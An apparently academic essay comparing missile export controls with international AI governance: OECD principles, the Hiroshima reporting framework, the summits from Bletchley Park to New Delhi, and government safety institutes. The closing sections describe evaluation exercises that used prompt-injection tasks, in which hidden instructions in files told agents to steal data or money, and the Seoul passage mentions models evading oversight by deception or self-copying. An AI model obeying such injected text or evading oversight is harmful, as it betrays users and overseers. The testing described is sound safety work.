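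The partners have made real changes through these procedures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. The partners extended the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological ones. They also applied the presumption of denial to any missile, whatever its size, that a government judged was meant to deliver any of these weapons. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) replaced the 1987 Guidelines with the new text from 7 January 1993. This was a change within the regime, because the partners agreed to apply the same belief and the same duty of restraint to more weapons.

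### One export request

Suppose a company in a partner state wants to sell a foreign air force a drone that can carry 600 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres. The company applies to its own government for a licence. The other partners have no vote, because the regime "does not take export licensing decisions as a group", according to a handbook to the Annex (MTCR, 2017).

Officials compare the drone with the Annex and find that it exceeds both thresholds, so they start from a presumption of refusal. They then weigh six factors, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will obtain the drone. They should approve the sale only on "rare occasions", and only if the buyer's government makes a binding promise to use the drone solely for the stated purpose and not to modify, copy or resell it without consent. The exporting government also takes responsibility for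 ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use.

If the officials refuse, they report the denial to the other partners, who will recognise the buyer if it approaches their own companies. The published Guidelines do not oblige those partners to refuse as well. If the air force orders an unlisted component instead, the exporter still needs a licence if its government has warned it that the part may be meant for a system that delivers nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

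This exchange of information has worked unevenly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that 65 percent of members did not report their denials on time. The association, an American advocacy group, also suggests that partners should report approvals. This would fill a larger gap, because denials show that a partner has kept the rule, and a breach would normally take the form of an approval. The current system therefore helps partners catch evasive buyers more than it helps them catch each other, although a government would struggle to hide a fleet of large drones for long after delivery.

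### Did it slow the spread of missiles?

Spector credits diplomacy built around the MTCR's standards with several successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990, and Taiwan dropped a satellite launcher with military potential that year. Brazil gave up two missile programmes in the early 1990s. South Africa abandoned a ballistic missile and a closely related space launcher in 1994, and Libya agreed in 2003 to eliminate its Category I missiles.

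Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, however, all expanded their ballistic missile forces while outside the regime. By 2018, India had tested a missile with a range of at least 3,500 kilometres, and North Korea had one that could reach the western United States. An Arms Control Association article described the regime's achievements in limiting such weapons as "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

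Even the successes are hard to attribute to the MTCR. Spector concedes that virtually all of them had help from outside events, including changes of leadership, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the wish of many governments to join the Western economic and security system. Several states were also giving up nuclear or chemical weapons at the time, which made the missiles easier to give up. In his view, the regime established a common goal that diplomats could pursue when such opportunities arose.

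American pressure is the hardest of these causes to separate from the regime. In several cases, the United States would support a country's membership only if that country first eliminated its Category I missiles, and it required South Africa to end its space launcher programme too. South Korea accepted a 300-kilometre limit on its missiles in a 2001 agreement with the United States, and Spector lists this among the successes. But Brockmann and colleagues report that the United States raised the limit to 800 kilometres in 2012 and removed all restrictions in 2021. The MTCR remained in force throughout, and it restricts exports rather than possession. The bilateral agreement therefore explains South Korea's restraint better than the regime does.

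The failures offer some evidence that the controls worked where they applied. Iran and North Korea advanced partly by secretly helping each other, and they also obtained goods from Chinese companies. Both routes bypassed the partners' licensing offices, which suggests that buying from the partners' companies had become difficult. But the governments most determined to build missiles were also the most likely to look for other suppliers, so this pattern may overstate the controls' effect.

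The regime's clearest independent contribution is the Annex, its list of controlled goods. The UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind states, used the Annex to define the missile goods that states could not send to Iran or North Korea. In 2004, the Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to maintain effective export controls, and some governments outside the MTCR have since adopted the list.

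### China's promises

China has never been a partner, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines. Spector quotes two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who counted Chinese pledges in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to halt missile exports. But Chinese companies continued to send missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. In 2002, Beijing published a control list that closely matched the MTCR's. It applied for membership in 2004, but some partners opposed its admission, including the United States, which cited weaknesses in China's export controls.

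The MTCR has no penalties, so the United States has used national sanctions. Washington penalised Chinese companies in 2003 and 2004 for sales to Iran, and others repeatedly after that. American officials have generally attributed the sales to weak Chinese enforcement rather than deliberate policy. If they are right, Beijing accepted the norm but could not or did not make its companies follow it. But the officials may have had diplomatic reasons to favour that explanation.

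China's own statements are better evidence of its attitude. In 2021, the United States agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometres. China questioned whether the sale was consistent with American commitments under the MTCR. That year it also sponsored a UN resolution against "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, but it later told the UN that the export control regimes played an important role. China appeals to the MTCR standard when it criticises the United States, but objects to how the partners apply it and whom they admit. This is partial convergence at most, and China's record of compliance is poor.

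### War between partners

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the regime more than any earlier dispute, because both countries are partners and Russia held the chair until that October. Brockmann and colleagues describe a near-total breakdown in relations between Russia and the West, which made consensus even harder to reach. Technical experts still discussed subjects such as hypersonic missiles and 3D printing, since they can exchange papers without a formal decision. The regime survived the shift in interests but became less able to change its rules.

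### The American drone decisions

The United States had wanted to loosen the rules on drones since before the war. The MTCR counts a drone as a missile if it can carry a heavy enough payload far enough, so the presumption of denial applied to large surveillance and attack drones. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to competitors outside the regime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States raised the subject at the 2017 plenary and proposed in 2018 that the partners treat some slower drones as Category II. The partners did not agree, mainly because Russia objected.

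In July 2020, the Trump administration made the change alone, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. In the announcement, reprinted by Defense-Aerospace, it called this an exercise of "national discretion" consistent with the Guidelines and invited other partners to follow. President Biden kept the policy. In January 2025, he also loosened controls on Category I exports, including missiles and space launchers, to certain countries with strong export controls of their own (Arms Control Association, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*, 2025).

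The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department will review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The Guidelines exempt crewed aircraft, so treating drones similarly removes the presumption of denial. One expected result was the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The department still called the MTCR "an important component" of American security policy.

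The US government presents all this as a new interpretation of rules whose purpose it still accepts, which in Krasner's terms would be a change within the regime. That position has some basis, because the Guidelines leave the final decision to each government and a slow drone that returns to base is in some ways more like an aircraft than a missile. The US government also says it still checks each sale for proliferation risks.

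The argument has two weaknesses. The Guidelines allow discretion over individual sales on rare occasions, whereas the United States has adopted a standing policy for a whole class of drones. Before that, it had also spent more than two years asking its partners to amend the rule, which it would hardly have needed to do if the rule already allowed these exports. In 1993 all the partners agreed on a new text, but this time the most powerful partner has departed in practice from a text that has not changed, which is closer to a weakening of the regime.

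The other partners' reaction does not settle the matter. Brockmann and colleagues call the international response to the 2020 decision muted. The partners may have accepted the new reading, or they may not have wanted a quarrel with Washington. Some also had an interest in the trade, since France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had all bought Category I drones from the United States. Clearer evidence would be several partners adopting the American reading for their own exports, or one refusing a comparable sale and citing the old rule.

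The exception may also spread. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise the same step for conventionally armed missiles. By contrast, CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 decision modest and argues that Washington should see the spread of American missiles and drones to chosen countries as "part of the solution". A government that adopted this view would replace the founding principle, and if the other partners followed, the regime itself would change. American policy has not gone that far. A Commerce Department rule of August 2026 eased exports of many smaller drones but, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*, kept the missile-related controls at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres.

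### What made the controls workable

When the MTCR began, a small group of governments could control much of the missile supply, so their licensing decisions could make a real difference to buyers. Brockmann and colleagues count only 13 states that exported new missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021, and eight of them are MTCR partners. Drones are harder to control this way because China and the United Arab Emirates reportedly export Category I models without being partners.

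The goods are also physical, so customs officers can stop a rocket engine at a border, but an engineer can send a design file abroad without shipping anything. The partners apply the same controls to design and production technology as to equipment, as far as their national laws allow, but they have fewer chances to intercept the technology.

Finally, the partners could define what they wanted to control by range and payload, which are measurable, so officials in different countries can apply the same threshold to the same missile. Newer technologies often lack agreed technical standards for the Annex, and a threshold may soon be out of date. For example, some 3D printers came under control only because they contained lasers that the partners had listed for another reason. When the partners changed the thresholds for some of those lasers, the controls covered fewer printers.

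## Shared AI principles: the OECD, the G20, UNESCO and the G7

Governments began their work on AI with statements of values, whereas the partners in the missile regime began with a list of goods to control. The most influential statement came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and writes common standards for them.

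### How one text spread

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first AI standard that governments agreed on together. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings, and the member governments adopted the text in May 2019. It sets out five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems and makes five recommendations to governments. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it are expected to "do their best" to implement it.

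A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the principles now had formal support well beyond the wealthy democracies. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

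UNESCO's recommendation has ten principles, but the OECD's five all have close counterparts among them, as the headings show.

| OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Unchanged | Sustainability |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy | Fairness and non-discrimination; privacy and data protection |
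| Transparency and explainability | Unchanged | Transparency and explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Unchanged | Safety and security |
| Accountability | Unchanged | Responsibility and accountability |

The OECD has revised its text twice. In 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI. In 2024 it added passages on false information, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The main beliefs and duties stayed the same, so in Krasner's terms these were changes within a regime, if one exists.

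Any government may adhere to the recommendation. By December 2023, eight non-members had done so, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine, according to a review of its first five years (OECD, 2024). China and Russia were not among them.

### What counting principles can show

Other organisations were writing similar texts at the same time, and several groups of researchers have measured how much the texts agree. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from governments, companies and other bodies, and recorded which principles each one contained. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Most of these documents were older than the OECD's recommendation, which suggests that the OECD wrote down terms that were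 already in use.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found more agreement in 2020. They sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 35 each, and human control of technology in about 70 percent. Part of the difference comes from their method. Each theme covers several narrower principles, and a document counts towards a theme if it contains any one of them.

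Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, measured whether large companies publicly acknowledge particular AI risks, which is closer to measuring conduct. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded the relevant passages against a list of 24 risks, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent.

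The risks that companies acknowledged were often those in the older guidelines. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, where AI systems act against human goals or values. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded. The OECD addresses its principles to everyone who operates AI, but most large companies have yet to acknowledge in public that AI poses any risk.

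Even with a larger sample, counts of this kind could overstate agreement, because two organisations may use the same word to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. The 2019 OECD text says that AI developers and operators should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", and the G20 text repeats the phrase. China, Russia, Germany and the United States all endorsed the G20 text, but their governments probably understood democratic values differently.

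Copying also inflates counts of how many bodies agree. When the G20 repeats the OECD's wording, a researcher who counts documents records two bodies in agreement, although only the OECD drafted the text. Shared wording is also weak evidence that each government expects the others to act on it, which Krasner's definition requires. A government may sign a list of values simply because signing doesn't require it to do anything.

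### What governments did next

The OECD's 2024 review offers some evidence of how governments have acted. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adhering governments had one, and the OECD's database listed 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. The OECD takes this activity as proof that governments are implementing the recommendation.

The OECD recommendation asks governments to invest in AI research, build digital infrastructure and train workers. Most governments that want a share of a growing industry would probably do much of this anyway, and Krasner would not count actions taken for that reason as regime behaviour.

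Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both binding law, adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. Keohane proposed this kind of affirmative reference as a test of whether a regime exists. However, a shared definition only settles what a law covers, and the duties in both texts came from elsewhere.

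The OECD also sent the adhering governments a questionnaire. Those that reported difficulties said the main one was turning such general principles into practical measures, and some asked for a system to monitor progress. Only 17 governments answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered one about its risks.

Their difficulty is understandable, because four of the five principles contain qualifications such as "appropriate to the context" or "where technically feasible". If one government makes banks explain every automated refusal of a loan, and another only makes them disclose that they use AI, both can claim to have secured "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", as the transparency principle requires. Nobody can measure compliance with a principle like this until someone writes a more specific rule, such as the missile controls' threshold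 of a 500-kilogram payload.

### A regime around the OECD?

The political scientist Lewin Schmitt argued in 2021 that a "nascent" AI regime was forming. It was fragmented and had several centres, he wrote, but it gravitated around the OECD, whose expertise other bodies relied on and whose standards they adopted.

Schmitt's best evidence was the G20's use of the OECD principles. He also pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted and 15 founding members launched in 2020. It adopted the same principles and placed its secretariat at the OECD. He even thought that China had fully accepted the G20 principles, but his evidence for this, a speech that Xi Jinping gave in November 2020, was weak.

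Schmitt accepted that the OECD had no power to regulate. He studied institutions and the links between them, and mostly left aside what their texts required. His evidence therefore shows that the OECD was the best-connected institution in the field, but not that anyone's expectations about conduct had converged. He thus uses "regime" in a weaker sense than Krasner did.

Some later events support him. The Global Partnership has merged with the OECD's own work on AI, European lawmakers adopted the OECD's definition, and the G7 asked the OECD to monitor its code of conduct for AI companies. When the OECD revised the principles in 2024, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, called them "a global reference point for AI policymaking" in an OECD announcement. These events support his description, although he was not a neutral judge.

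*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) instead described a regime complex, meaning several partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. It observed that no institution had become the core global regulator of AI, as the World Trade Organization has for trade. Schmitt would not have disputed this. He differs from Tallberg and colleagues mainly over how much it matters that the other institutions keep borrowing from a single one.

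The OECD has since faced more competition. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, unlike the OECD, is open to all governments. Schmitt had suspected that governments might leave abstract principles to international organisations but draw back once the work turned to firm regulation. European governments did agree on binding rules, but they wrote them in the European Union and the Council of Europe rather than the OECD. On present evidence, Schmitt was right that the field would take its vocabulary from the OECD but overestimated how far that vocabulary would organise the rest of AI governance.

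### From principles to reports

At the UN meeting, Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, which has more than 150 member organisations, said that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof of good practice. Her organisation was launching a scheme to collect such proof, so she had an interest in making this claim. The G7 had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier.

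In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in response to generative AI. It produced guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code lists 11 actions, some more specific than anything in the OECD's principles. The OECD asks developers to "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure", whereas the G7 asks them to share evaluation reports and information on security risks and on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities", as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). Developers can tell from this which documents to prepare, although the code sets no threshold for what makes a capability dangerous.

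The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies that chose to apply the code were doing so. The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in 2024 and opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Six were American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other seven were Japanese. Japan had sponsored the process, and its companies appear to have followed their government's lead. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer had signed up.

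By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade press, called this modest for a project backed by the G7 economies. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by an American research and advocacy group, gave the same total for 4 May 2026, so the framework seems to have gained no new participants in early 2026.

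### Who checks the reports

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the reporting procedure. An organisation answers every question, attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and repeats this at least once a year. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They then publish the full report and display the organisation's name and logo on the OECD's website. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and the OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

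The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it misses the annual deadline or ignores a request for more information. It may also do so if someone finds that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but the published rules do not say who would investigate. OECD staff will notice a missing report at once, but a false one may stay on the website until a journalist, a former employee or a regulator exposes it.

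In the model of repeated cheating, restraint depended on the chance of detection and on how much a cheat could lose. The framework makes it almost certain that others will notice if a company fails to report, and it probably makes misconduct slightly easier to detect, because outsiders can compare a company's behaviour with its published account. But the penalty is small. If the OECD removes a company from the list, the company loses a logo on a web page, which would hurt it only if customers, investors or governments paid attention to the list.

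### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. The OECD relied on the organisations' own accounts, so its analysis is best read as a survey of what they wished to publicise. Saeri and colleagues call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

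In late May 2026, the OECD launched a second version of the reporting form to make the reports easier to compare. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so a reader can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each describes it. The form is also simpler, to attract smaller companies and those that use AI systems without developing them. The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 companies had pledged to report.

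The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its November 2026 post *Inside AI risk management*. Some of the remaining companies may simply be late. The OECD had set 1 September as the cut-off for its next analysis, but the November post gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

The new format has already produced figures on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Of these, 20 describe specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how they manage those risks over a system's lifetime. Only eight say they assess the whole system, including the underlying model and the tools and data an agent can access.

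These figures are more informative than those from the first round, because readers can now see where one organisation's practice falls short of the others'. They can't be generalised to the whole industry, since an organisation with poor practices can avoid embarrassment by not reporting. Saeri and colleagues recommend using reporting frameworks to ask companies which AI risks they face and which measures address them. Without that information, even a detailed description of a company's procedures leaves readers unable to judge whether they address its most serious problems.

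### The four questions

Most of what the OECD calls principles are norms in Krasner's sense, because they state how people who develop or operate AI ought to behave. The beliefs behind them, which are principles in his sense, appear mainly in the preamble. The central belief is that trust is "a key enabler of digital transformation", so people will adopt AI widely only if they can rely on it. AI governance therefore has both principles and norms, although the norms are vague.

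The shared AI principles contain very few rules. In the texts of 2019 and 2021, the closest thing to a rule is UNESCO's statement that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and each government decides whether its own programmes fit that description. The Hiroshima framework has clear rules about when and how to report, but none about how to build or operate an AI system.

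The texts can be changed through set procedures. The OECD's members revised their text in 2023 and 2024, and a committee must review it again by 2029. But there is no procedure for deciding whether a government or a company has broken a principle.

Governments' expectations largely converge on vocabulary. The examples in the OECD's review are mostly of governments citing the principles in their own strategies and guidelines, which shows that they find the wording useful. There would be much stronger evidence of convergence if a government delayed a policy because it relied on others to keep to the principles, or publicly criticized another for ignoring them.

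The OECD principles survived the arrival of generative AI, which transformed the technology they were written for, but this is weak evidence that they would outlast a shift in power or interest. The change did not set the adhering governments against their commitments, and governments give up little by following the principles. The Hiroshima framework is less than two years old. A better test will come when a company has to report something that could drive away customers.

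So far the texts provide little evidence of how the parties treat breaches, since a principle that allows for context is hard to break openly. The Hiroshima framework is more likely to provide some, because a company's own report contains specific statements that others can compare with its conduct. If a prominent developer acted against its report, the OECD would have to decide whether to remove the developer from the list, and the developer would have to explain itself or leave.

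## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The OECD's principles cover all kinds of AI. In 2023 the British government invited other governments to Bletchley Park to discuss a narrower subject, the dangers of the most capable models. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 has far more endorsers than any of the earlier texts, but it does not contain the word "risk".

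### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit met on 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Its purpose, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

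These governments agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that developers might fail to control their systems. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. In Krasner's terms, the belief about harm is a principle and the developers' responsibility is a norm. The declaration contains no rules, and the signatories accepted that each country might approach the risks differently.

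South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the next summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. The ministers wanted to move on to "actionable items", and they added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, whose full text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, but China signed neither document.

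The ministers came closer to writing rules than governments did at any other summit in the series. They described two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. An agreed threshold could have served the same purpose for AI models as the 500-kilogram payload threshold does for missiles. Companies made their own safety commitments at the same summit.

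### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The organisers focused mainly on AI in the public interest and the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission support the final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Business Standard reported.

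The two governments seem to have had different objections. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, aimed to spread the benefits of AI more widely. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, plus the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture. Early press counts were slightly lower. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 when the text was released, a day later than most people had expected.

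The declaration covers seven subjects, including access to computing resources, energy efficiency and workers' skills. For most of them, the endorsers only "take note" of a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on access to AI or a set of principles for retraining workers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

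The day before the declaration appeared, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report. The United States could endorse the declaration a day later without contradicting him because the text did not call on it to do anything. Its endorsement is therefore poor evidence that American expectations had converged with those of other countries.

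The New Delhi declaration sets no date for another meeting, but Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### How severe risk dropped out of the texts

| Summit | Who agreed | Severe risk from advanced AI | What they planned to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Possible "catastrophic" harm, deliberate or not | Build shared scientific knowledge and national policies |
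| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Propose thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | None mentioned | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US and China | None mentioned | Share tools and good practice voluntarily |

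The Paris signatories praised the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety. They also promised to keep addressing one risk, AI's effect on the integrity of information. But they did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

One sentence in the New Delhi declaration looks like a weaker version of one in the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters had replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and had left out understanding how to address the risks.

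The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the summit's official date, contains the same sentence, so the American delegation did not force this wording through at the last minute. However, that draft had already been revised, so the drafters may have softened the wording earlier to win over reluctant governments.

### Did a regime change, or had none formed?

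Krasner's categories allow three readings of this history. The mildest is that only the rules and procedures changed, while the governments kept the principles of 2023. None of them has withdrawn the Bletchley declaration, which also covered development and the digital divide, so the later hosts gave more space to subjects that had been there from the start. Governments had also handed much of the work on severe risk to an expert report and a network of institutes, and leaders may have felt less need to discuss it themselves. But there were hardly any rules to change. The planned thresholds were the nearest thing to one, and governments let the plan lapse without replacing it.

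A stronger reading is that the principles themselves changed. The central belief at Bletchley was that frontier models might do catastrophic harm and that governments should therefore cooperate. In New Delhi, it was that AI fulfils its promise only when everyone shares in the benefits. The norms also shifted, from developers' duty to make their systems safe towards helping poorer countries obtain AI. A reader with only the two texts would probably attribute them to two different regimes. But a government can hold both beliefs. The EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration while its law continued to impose safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

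The third reading, that no regime had yet formed, fits the evidence best. A regime should outlast a shift in power or interests, but the summit texts changed soon after the American government changed in January 2025. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused to sign in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. China signed every main text except those from Seoul. Governments also showed little sign of relying on one another to act on what they had signed. If they had, at least one would probably have asked in Paris what had happened to the thresholds.

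One objection is that joint declarations are a crude measure of what governments expect. A text for 90 governments will usually be vaguer than one for 28, so severe risk might have disappeared from the declarations even if the original signatories were as worried as before. This would help explain the New Delhi wording, but not why those governments produced no separate, stricter text, as smaller groups had done in Seoul. Some of the original signatories did continue technical work.

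### A network of government institutes

The British government set up the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test models and conduct safety research, a minister told the UK Parliament. Other governments founded similar bodies or gave the job to existing offices. In Seoul, leaders said they aimed to connect these bodies, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China and India are not members.

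The founding mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members' aims as advancing AI safety, helping governments and the public understand the risks of advanced systems, and suggesting ways to reduce harm. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

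The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the new name reflected the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement linked good measurement to public trust and wider adoption of AI, and said little about danger. The new aim is narrower than the old one, since a body that measures what models can do need not tell governments how to prevent harm. It may also have been easier for all ten members to support, including the American government, which stayed in the network though it was by then hostile to global governance of AI.

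### What the joint tests found

The network's joint tests have been mainly about testing methods. In the first, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through the same public tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their results differed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured a score of 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for the British team and 96.4 for the American one. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they corrected this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

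On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's run, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American team had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step. If governments had agreed on a rule for models that score above 80 on this test, it would have covered this model under the American result but not under the other two. Governments therefore need to agree on testing methods before they set common thresholds.

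*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested whether two models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages. Institutes supplied more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. Human graders also checked another AI model's verdicts and concluded that it could not yet replace them, especially in borderline cases.

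The third exercise dealt with AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of it, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In another group, the request was ordinary but carrying it out was risky. One such task was to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

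On average across the languages, the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one in about 23 percent. Both figures were far lower than in the earlier conversation tests. But they reflect incompetence as well as unsafe conduct, because graders also marked an agent down for refusing a harmless request and, in some tasks, for failing to operate its tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The teams also ran each test only once, and the two exercises used different models and tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

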